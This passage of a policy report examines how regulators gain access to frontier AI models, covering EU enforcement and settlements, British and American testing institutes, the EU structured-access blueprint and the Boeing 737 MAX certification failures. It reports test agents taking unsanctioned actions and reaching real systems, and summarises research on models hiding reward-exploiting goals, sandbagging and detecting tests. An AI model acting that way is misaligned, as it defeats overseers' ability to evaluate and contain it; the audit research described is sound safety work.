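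When a regulator finds a breach, other companies learn what the law forbids. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the Commission found X in breach of the duty to give researchers effective access to public data. AliExpress settled over the same duty, so outsiders got a list of improvements but no ruling on whether its earlier practice was unlawful. The fine over illegal products came with evidence that unsafe toys and counterfeits had stayed on sale after being flagged. People harmed by a company's conduct can use such findings in their own lawsuits, but a settlement gives them much less to use.

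Settlements do provide some guidance. Chapman quotes Commissioner Virkkunen calling the AliExpress decision an "illustration of the Commission’s expectations". The Commission also published the TikTok advertising decision in the Official Journal, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026). A detailed commitment about isolating AI agents during tests could become the standard other developers follow, and might come years before any court ruling.

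Losing a precedent matters more under the AI Act because the law is new. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that are still in testing, and a settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic over the intrusions would leave the next developer free to raise that question. The Commission might prefer this if it expects to lose. But if it keeps settling because it doubts its powers, it will gradually lose bargaining power, since companies can read the same legal arguments. A partial settlement on the AliExpress model would be better. The Commission could make the companies' improvements to their test environments binding at once and still seek a ruling on whether the Act applied. To do so, it would have to word the decision so that "no further grounds for action" covered only the risk the companies had promised to reduce.

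## The British and American institutes: access without power to punish

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most advanced models but can't fine their developers or give them orders, and neither can the American centre that does similar work. They therefore have no enforcement powers to trade for access. Giving the testing to such bodies could address the worry that Commission officials will go easy on a company because they want to see its models. The idea is more attractive because UK AISI had Mythos months before any EU body did. But both bodies still need developers to cooperate, and they or their ministers can still give something up in return, because they control what the public learns about the results.

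### A research body inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, notes that ministers created the institute in November 2023 without passing a law. It can't compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to hand over a model before release. So if the institute publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing worrying, never received the model or chose not to publish its findings.

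Because the institute can't demand access, it has to offer developers something. It can offer to test their models for dangers to national security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, states that only governments can do this testing, because it requires very sensitive knowledge. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help somebody build a biological weapon can't easily hire a private firm that knows state secrets.

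The institute also has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, including well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, but The Decoder counted only three advanced models that it had tested before their public launch. On that count, early access was rarer than the institute's reputation suggests. Testing after launch is still useful, since officials may get a version with fewer safeguards than customers do.

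### From Mythos to Mythos 5.1

*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and Mythos was the first model to complete every step on its own. The institute said it couldn't be certain that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Two days later, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the heightened risk and how to respond.

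The six days are counted from the announcement, not from when the institute received the model, so they measure how quickly it could publish rather than test. Even so, British companies got a warning from a public body that had used the model, while EU authorities still had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

By late July the institute was testing agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, more than six weeks before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents went beyond the test and reached real systems. The institute found no resulting harm, but the incidents showed the risks of giving agents internet access, tools and credentials and of reducing their safeguards.

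These results were awkward for two companies whose goodwill the institute needs, and for the institute itself, because its own tests had failed to contain the agents. That the institute reported them is some evidence that dependence on developers does not stop it from reporting bad news. The evidence is weaker because the companies had already disclosed break-ins of their own that summer, which had actual victims.

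If the unnamed source in Business Standard was right that the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, its earlier tests, technical reputation and lack of enforcement powers were together not enough to secure access to the next version, although the American government may have influenced the decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests before release, but they warn that a way of working built around such access has been "under threat".

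### The American centre and the June order

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

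The American centre, CAISI, also tests models by agreement with their developers. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the centre can test in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

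In the same announcement, NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says one purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". It also describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre has no fines to waive, but it has more than one task, and officials who also track whether American companies are ahead of their foreign rivals have a reason to be discreet about an American model's faults.

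The White House seems to have done more than the developers to silence the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took a section describing the new agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave that instruction. They expected the centre to keep testing models internally.

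Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the removals and the blocked reports. Some of the centre's work may still have become public, because a release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cites a joint preliminary evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes. According to AP, OpenAI called for more money and support for the centre, which is some evidence against the idea that developers wanted it weakened.

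The administration meanwhile built a second route for testing. In June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

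The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it largely from people who attended meetings on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define which of them count as state of the art. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

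A near-final model gives officials the best idea of what customers will get, but testing that late leaves little time to fix anything and can't catch an agent that escapes during development, as several did in the summer. Axios also found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. If Washington helps to choose the partners, a British or European body might need the American government's approval as well as the developer's.

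On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a separate, one-page accord. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies hire their own examiners. His question is reasonable, because the companies can limit those examiners' access or stop using them.

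### What the public knows about the terms

Neither country has made public the detailed terms that would show how much the testers gave up for access. Official announcements, the order and press reports give only part of the picture:

| Question | UK AISI | American centre and June order |
|---|---|---|
| How early does access come? | Before release for some models; no guaranteed period | Before release for some models; up to 30 days before trusted partners under the order |
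| Who publishes the results? | The institute publishes some | The centre stopped in June; the order's benchmark is classified |
| What may a developer review or cut? | Not public | Not public; the order allows for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms |
| What follows a bad result? | The developer decides; the institute can't block a release | The developer decides under the agreements; the order creates no licence to refuse |

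The third row matters most. A developer can reasonably check a draft for trade secrets or for instructions that would help an attacker. But if the developer can also object to conclusions, the published report is partly the company's own, and readers should trust it less. It is unclear from public accounts of the Mythos tests whether Anthropic saw the results before publication, whether the institute may publish against a developer's wishes, or what it would lose by doing so.

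Publishing these clauses would reveal little sensitive information. A contract can state how many days a developer has to comment, and on what grounds it can ask for cuts, without describing any model. The European code of practice already limits how long signatories can delay independent evaluators' findings.

The fourth row needs qualifying, because a body with no powers can belong to a government that has them. The commerce secretary directs the centre, and he also cleared some partners to use Mythos 5 again after the June shutdown. There is no public sign that the centre's tests led to the shutdown or to his decision. But whatever its agreement says, a developer can't assume that talking to Commerce Department testers will have no consequences.

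The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can check either decision. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard, because their contracts restrict outside work and developers don't fund them. The government would keep the final decision. This would take longer, but it addresses both dependence on developers and the government's habit of checking its own work. It is unclear whether the arrangement would survive a White House that wanted to keep the results secret.

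### Whether testers should also enforce

The main argument for keeping testers apart from enforcers is that engineers can speak more freely to a researcher who can't open a case. The institutes' access to models without safeguards suggests that developers share sensitive things voluntarily. But the Commission can probably demand similar access, so the institutes' access shows only that a public body can get it without legal powers.

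A tester that doesn't enforce can also work more quickly. The Commission must complete formal steps before it evaluates a model, and must be able to defend its findings in court. The British institute can report what a model did without alleging or proving that anyone broke a law, so it can publish bad results more easily.

Recruitment is the weakest of the usual arguments. Farrell attributes the institute's success partly to faster hiring approvals and to salaries for technical experts of up to double the normal civil service rate. Neither depends on its lack of powers, and an enforcement agency could have both if its government agreed. Some researchers may prefer science to legal work, but an agency could let them do only the science.

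Critics of separating testing from enforcement argue that a tester without legal powers depends on the companies it tests. It may be tempted to soften a report to get any access at all, whereas a regulator that can demand a model may be tempted to drop a case in return for something extra, such as early access. Softening a report is less dramatic than dropping a case, but it could happen more often, since the tester needs access to every new model. It would also be harder to detect, because a paragraph left out of a report leaves less trace than a case that a regulator never brought.

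The other objection is that the findings may not lead to any action. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, praised UK AISI's technical skill but said it was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If UK AISI's testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, ministers and perhaps the public, but they depend on others to act.

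Informing ministers can still achieve a good deal. In late November the institute briefed Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on the growing risks from AI, and he asked it to publish its letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He then set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international guardrails. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credit his new interest to the letter and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. An independent regulator further from ministers might not have had that effect. But the arrangement also lets a prime minister leave an unwelcome letter unpublished, and Rost points out that ministers have already removed bias and wider social harms from the institute's remit.

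American officials are divided over a similar question. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen, but the centre's silence since June so far lends more support to the critics' fear.

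### Giving the British institute legal powers

Campaigners and members of Parliament who want stronger powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn UK AISI into a regulator that can set and enforce safety standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session that would create a regulator separate from the institute.

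According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the proposed regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and stop a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours a dedicated regulator that could compel access.

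The government has so far preferred to keep the system voluntary. In July 2025 Clark answered a parliamentary question about statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A medical regulator can judge a hospital's diagnostic tool this way, but the approach works much less well for an agent that breaks into other people's systems during a test, before there is any use to regulate. Ministers may have recognised this problem. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider mandatory testing before release if existing mechanisms failed (UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and in December the prime minister was still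 asking companies to work with the institute.

One objection to legal powers is that Britain could lose the cooperation it already has. A company that now sends a model weeks early might wait until the legal deadline and involve its lawyers. The separate regulator that MPs prefer would partly answer this objection, but developers will treat the institute's researchers as inspectors if the institute passes everything it learns to the regulator. Passing on nothing would leave the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute identified. A workable rule might let the researchers keep ordinary results confidential but require them to report a serious danger, with the threshold written down before any test begins.

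Britain's bargaining position is also weak. The leading developers are mostly American and could delay a British release if they disliked the terms. A British statute couldn't override an American export control any more than the AI Act can. Rost adds that some models can detect testing and change their behaviour, so a compulsory test could still miss a dangerous ability. That limits what to expect from legal access, but it doesn't justify leaving access to the developer, who could refuse to allow any test.

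The smallest useful change would be to require the institute to publish every refusal of access, with the name of the model and the developer's reason. This would give nobody the power to fine a company and would leave the researchers' working relationships mostly intact. If the rule had applied in September, the public would have known whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and whether the American government had told it to.

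## The EU's blueprint for access to advanced models

British and American officials test advanced models on terms that neither government has published in detail. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised to publish some terms, at least for organisations that want to use a model for defence. The plan came out on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. At that point ENISA had been invited to use Mythos but could not yet use it.

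### What the Commission proposes

The Commission accepts that safety can justify a restricted release, but it objects that developers often don't explain which organisations qualify or how they choose them. In response, it is writing a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA. Structured access means that a developer lets approved people use a model under controlled conditions without handing the model over. Toby Shevlane set out this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), and Project Glasswing uses it.

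The blueprint is to set access criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It should also explain how to identify these organisations and how secure they must be. Developers would tell European bodies early about planned access programmes, and organisations with access to the same model would share what they learn. The plan does not specify how long before a general release any of this should happen. It covers only defensive access for cybersecurity, so it would not help the AI Office check whether a provider obeys the law.

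Developers would be free to ignore the blueprint, which the Commission says will create no new obligations for them. The Record points out that the whole plan has no legal force. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the European Parliament in July that the blueprint would matter for "the choice of the trusted users", according to IAPP. But the Commission would only publish advice on that choice, while under the American order of June the government helps choose a developer's trusted partners.

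The plan separates testing for compliance from testing for defence. For compliance, the Commission will fund a European evaluation capacity in 2027, because most of the organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU. Signatories of the code of practice could hire it for the external tests they must arrange, and they must send any external report to the AI Office. The office could therefore see independent results on a new model without ordering an evaluation, although the developer would still choose the evaluator.

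For defence, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to run a platform where organisations can try models on simulated networks. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform will not help anyone a developer has refused access.

The Commission promised both the blueprint and the platform by the end of 2026. As of 4 December, it does not appear to have published the blueprint. ENISA obtained access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by negotiating with each company, before any common criteria existed. The Commission can still include in the blueprint the terms that those negotiations did not make public.

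### Purpose, and access deep enough to serve it

Each agreement should state what the access is for. Without a stated purpose, ENISA's staff would not know whether they may record dangerous behaviour they notice in Mythos while scanning a network. Officials could also wrongly present a successful defensive trial as evidence that the model is safe. The word "access" causes confusion too. Euronews (2026) reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access to Mythos, two months before the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing it.

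The purpose of access also determines how deep it must go. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send questions and read answers miss a good deal. Testers who can see a model's internal calculations can search for weaknesses more efficiently, and those who can retrain it can find abilities that its refusals conceal.

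Later experiments support this only in part. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit that this was its aim. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. This is a small experiment on one model, and because the team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, it can't show which mattered more.

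Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less support for deep access. They built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. An AI agent looking for those behaviours did best with tools that only questioned the model, although tools that examined its internals sometimes helped. So a regulator that demands access to a model's internals may learn very little if its staff don't know how to read them.

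The case for letting testers retrain a model is stronger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately perform badly on tests. One team trained several models, some of which acted weaker than they were, and a second team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. Questioning failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well. Retraining them on a single correct example of the task consistently brought out their full ability. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was underperforming deliberately. That matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model, because the thief could retrain it too.

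These results suggest roughly how much access each kind of test needs:

| What the tester wants to know | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the filters stop ordinary users from misusing the model? | The version customers get |
| Can the model carry out a cyberattack? | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning and enough computing time |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to retrain it |
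| Does the model have aims its developer did not intend? | Its training data or internals, and preferably both |
| Could someone steal the weights? | The machines that hold them and the staff who guard them |
| Can the model find flaws in a hospital's software? | A working account whose filters do not block defensive work |

If a tester's access is too shallow for the question it is investigating, it may report that it found no danger when it had little chance of finding any. The developer can then quote the report. Access deeper than the question requires puts the model at risk for no benefit.

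### The regulator as a target

Developers can reasonably object that a regulator with a copy of a dangerous model gives thieves a second place to steal it from. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and reached documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of those documents appeared online the next month. Stolen weights would be worse, because nobody could take the model back. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and thought it would take years to build defences that could keep out the most capable states. The Commission is unlikely to protect weights better than the developers do.

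The best reply is that testers rarely need their own copy of a model. Casper and colleagues proposed that developers give outsiders deep access through controlled interfaces or secure rooms on the developers' premises. Hungary has made a related proposal to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. But developers can more easily watch testers who work on their premises, which is why the Commission's power to have logging switched off matters. These testers also depend on the developer for computing power, and a developer that is short of it may not give them much.

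Greece would rather build up the Commission's own resources. Its digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, proposed on 1 December that the AI Office use the computing power of Europe's AI Factories, a network of publicly funded supercomputing centres. He wanted it to check models' safeguards without relying on companies' assurances, Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports. The office could use the centres to run its own testing software and to examine models whose weights are already public. The centres would be a poor place to store the weights of a model like Mythos, because many researchers and companies use them. In May 2020 intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries, forcing operators to take them offline.

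Attackers have reason to target defensive users even though those users don't hold the model's weights. A stolen login might give an attacker a version of the model with fewer filters. The flaws the model finds are also worth stealing. Euronews reports that, according to American security agencies, Mythos found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. A European agency that did the same would hold a list of its own government's weak points until someone fixed them. Some delay to ENISA's access while the EU set up safeguards was therefore justified.

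Strict security requirements exclude small organisations. A regional hospital probably needs more help finding flaws than a large bank does, but it is less likely to pass a security check. An approved cybersecurity company could run the model on the hospital's behalf, and the blueprint's list of recipients seems to allow this.

### Trade secrets and bad results

Developers also fear for their trade secrets, and they have a particular reason to in the Commission's case. The Commission promises in the same plan to secure access to foreign models and to build European competitors to them. It has awarded public computing time to a consortium that is developing an advanced open model, and it is preparing a joint research effort with France and Germany. An American company might worry that source code it shows the Commission will reach officials who are supporting its competitors.

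Article 78 of the AI Act addresses part of this fear. Officials who apply the Act must protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary and delete it when they no longer need it. A company could also sue the EU for damages after a leak, but damages would not undo the leak. The Commission could keep staff who have examined a provider's model from working on Commission programmes for European developers, at least for a year or two. Article 78 doesn't clearly cover organisations that receive a model only for defence. A private security company would be bound mainly by its contract, so the blueprint should say what that contract needs to contain.

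Secrecy rules can also be too strict. If ENISA uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used program, it must be able to tell the program's maker so that the flaw can be fixed. It should also be able to tell the AI Office if the model does something dangerous, such as attacking a system outside the test. Developers may reply that defensive users would then be informing on them, and that they would offer less access as a result. As a compromise, the blueprint could adopt the rule that would suit the British institute, under which recipients have to report only dangers defined in advance.

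Recipients also need protection when they publish, since an agency that may lose its access has the same reason as the British institute to soften a report. The code of practice has rules against retaliation and long delays to publication, but the Commission's plan has no equivalent for public bodies that receive a model for defence. Copying those rules into the blueprint would be simple. During the permitted delay, the developer could ask the recipient to remove trade secrets and instructions useful to attackers, but it could not object to the conclusions.

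### New versions and foreign governments

An agreement that covers only one version of a model soon loses its value. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 did not extend to Mythos 5.1. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which a British government source said that UK AISI had not tested the newer version either. The source also said national security officials feared this was a sign of what was to come.

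In its plan, the Commission cites UK AISI research finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone doubled within months. If negotiating access to each version takes more than three months, ENISA could therefore remain permanently behind the attackers it is preparing for. Negotiating each version separately would also let a developer reopen the terms with every release, after the agency has come to depend on the model.

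The blueprint could provide that an approved organisation receives each new version when comparable partners do, unless the developer gives a written reason. The blueprint already envisages early notice of planned access programmes, and the Commission could extend this to new versions. A developer could fairly argue that a new version may be more dangerous and that it should decide again who can be trusted with it. That would justify rechecking that the recipient's security is good enough, but hardly renegotiating the scope of access.

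The written reason might be that a foreign government has forbidden it. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* quotes the Commission's president as warning on 30 November that, if Europe relies on foreign AI, "others will decide what we get". The blueprint is supposed to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, but the Commission has not said what they would be.

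None of the obvious measures is very satisfactory. A copy of the weights in Europe would keep working if an American company had to switch off its service, but the American government could forbid the transfer, and developers worry about such a copy becoming a target. An order like the one in June would still block European evaluators sent to laboratories in California, because it also applied to foreigners inside the United States. The Commission also wants to develop European models, which it estimates would cost hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private money.

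More modest measures would probably help sooner. Agencies could hold accounts with several developers, since the June order named only Anthropic's models. Donny Greenberg, an Anthropic engineer, told the European Parliament in July that he expected rivals to have similar models within months, according to IAPP. Agencies could also practise with open models, which the Commission says can already improve Europe's defences. Open models would be weaker, but practising with them would prepare staff and procedures, so agencies would lose less time when access to a better model returned.

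### No side-promise on enforcement

If an access agreement comes with an understanding that the regulator will be lenient with the developer, enforcement weakens and the public may never find out. Officially, the Commission makes no such promises. On 1 December Commissioner Virkkunen said that providers must not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026).

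However, the plan links access to compliance. The Commission expects the blueprint to identify safety measures that can complement a provider's duty to reduce systemic risks, and it gives staged access as an example from the code. A developer with an unrelated compliance problem could use that link to ask for credit, so the blueprint should set the same limit as a commitment decision and give credit only for the risk that the access reduces.

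A second difficulty is that the Commission could become a customer of the companies it supervises, because the plan says it and the member states will explore joint procurement of advanced models. A buyer who needs a good price and early delivery has another reason to avoid a dispute with the seller. Joint purchasing might still be worthwhile for small countries with little bargaining power, but AI Office officials should stay out of the negotiations.

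The simplest protection would be a standard clause in every agreement stating that access does not affect the Commission's power to request information, order an evaluation or impose a fine. The Commission could publish the clause with the blueprint and report each year which developers had accepted it. A dishonest official could still make a private promise, but the clause would make clear that the official had no authority to do so. A developer that refused to sign would have to explain what it expected in return for access.

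## Boeing and the US aviation regulator: how dependence on a firm weakens oversight

A clause of that kind would rule out an explicit trade, but it would do much less to stop a regulator from going easy on a company because it relies on the company's staff to tell it what needs checking. The best-documented example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and relied heavily on Boeing's engineers when it approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Prosecutors later made an explicit trade with Boeing, suspending a criminal charge in return for money and cooperation, and that also went badly.

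### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do some of the checking. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives check on the agency's behalf whether a design meets its rules. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and the FAA can still refuse a certificate, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

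The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff into how this worked for the 737 MAX. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations, so its facts are harder to dismiss than its conclusions.

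One of those documents is a survey that Boeing ran among its authorized representatives in 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### What the FAA did not learn

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. On both fatal flights, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

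Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose the test.

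In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the notes of their meeting, presenting it as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with them. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

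Some representatives noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and after a test flight in 2016 a representative raised concerns about false readings. Colleagues discounted the 2016 warning, and the FAA never heard about it. The representatives were the people best placed to warn the regulator, but they raised these concerns only with their employer.

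The committee also blamed the FAA. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and it asked Boeing too few questions. Its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

The FAA also failed to act on a violation it knew about. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. With an authorized representative's consent, Boeing planned to postpone the repair until 2020, and it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the first crash. The FAA's acting head confirmed in 2019 that the alert had to work on every plane, but more than a year later the committee knew of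 no penalty. This looks like unannounced forbearance, though the FAA's reasons are unclear.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. They may have been largely right, since several of the most damaging omissions broke no rule. The committee took that as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

### The bargain with prosecutors

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the case. In a deferred prosecution agreement like this one, prosecutors file a charge and drop it after a fixed period if the company keeps its promises. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. That group sets training requirements.

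Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Another $1.77 billion went to the airlines that had bought the plane, many of which would probably have demanded compensation anyway, and $500 million went to the victims' families. For three years Boeing also had to cooperate with prosecutors, commit no federal felony and run a programme to prevent fraud.

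Prosecutors gave up a trial and a possible conviction. According to the legal digest PubKGroup, they also decided against an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to particular individuals and did not think it pervasive, although they considered Boeing's cooperation significantly delayed. Less than four months earlier, the committee's staff had described a "culture of concealment" at the company. Without a monitor, prosecutors depended more on Boeing's account of its own progress.

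On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations. On 14 May, the Justice Department made a narrower finding of breach: Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The department had always planned to review Boeing's compliance after the agreement expired, so it might have reached the same finding without the accident.

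It then tried twice more to settle:

| Agreement | What Boeing accepted | What happened to the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and three years of promises | Prosecutors suspended it, then found a breach in May 2024 |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | A conviction and a $243.6 million fine | The judge rejected the deal in December 2024 |
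| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending | The judge dismissed it in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request |

The 2025 deal included another $445 million for the families (Richer 2025, *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department over deadly 737 Max*). Boeing had broken its first agreement but still avoided a conviction. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company. This is a little surprising because Boeing had admitted the deception in 2021, although a jury had acquitted its former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

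The families had little influence over any of this. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2022 that prosecutors should have consulted them before the first agreement, but later concluded that he had no power to give them a remedy. An appeals court ruled in December 2023 that their challenge was premature. On 31 March 2026 the same court held that Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement and made the challenge moot. It also rejected their challenge to the 2025 deal. The ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the Justice Department. However, Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families "affirmatively supported" the 2025 deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

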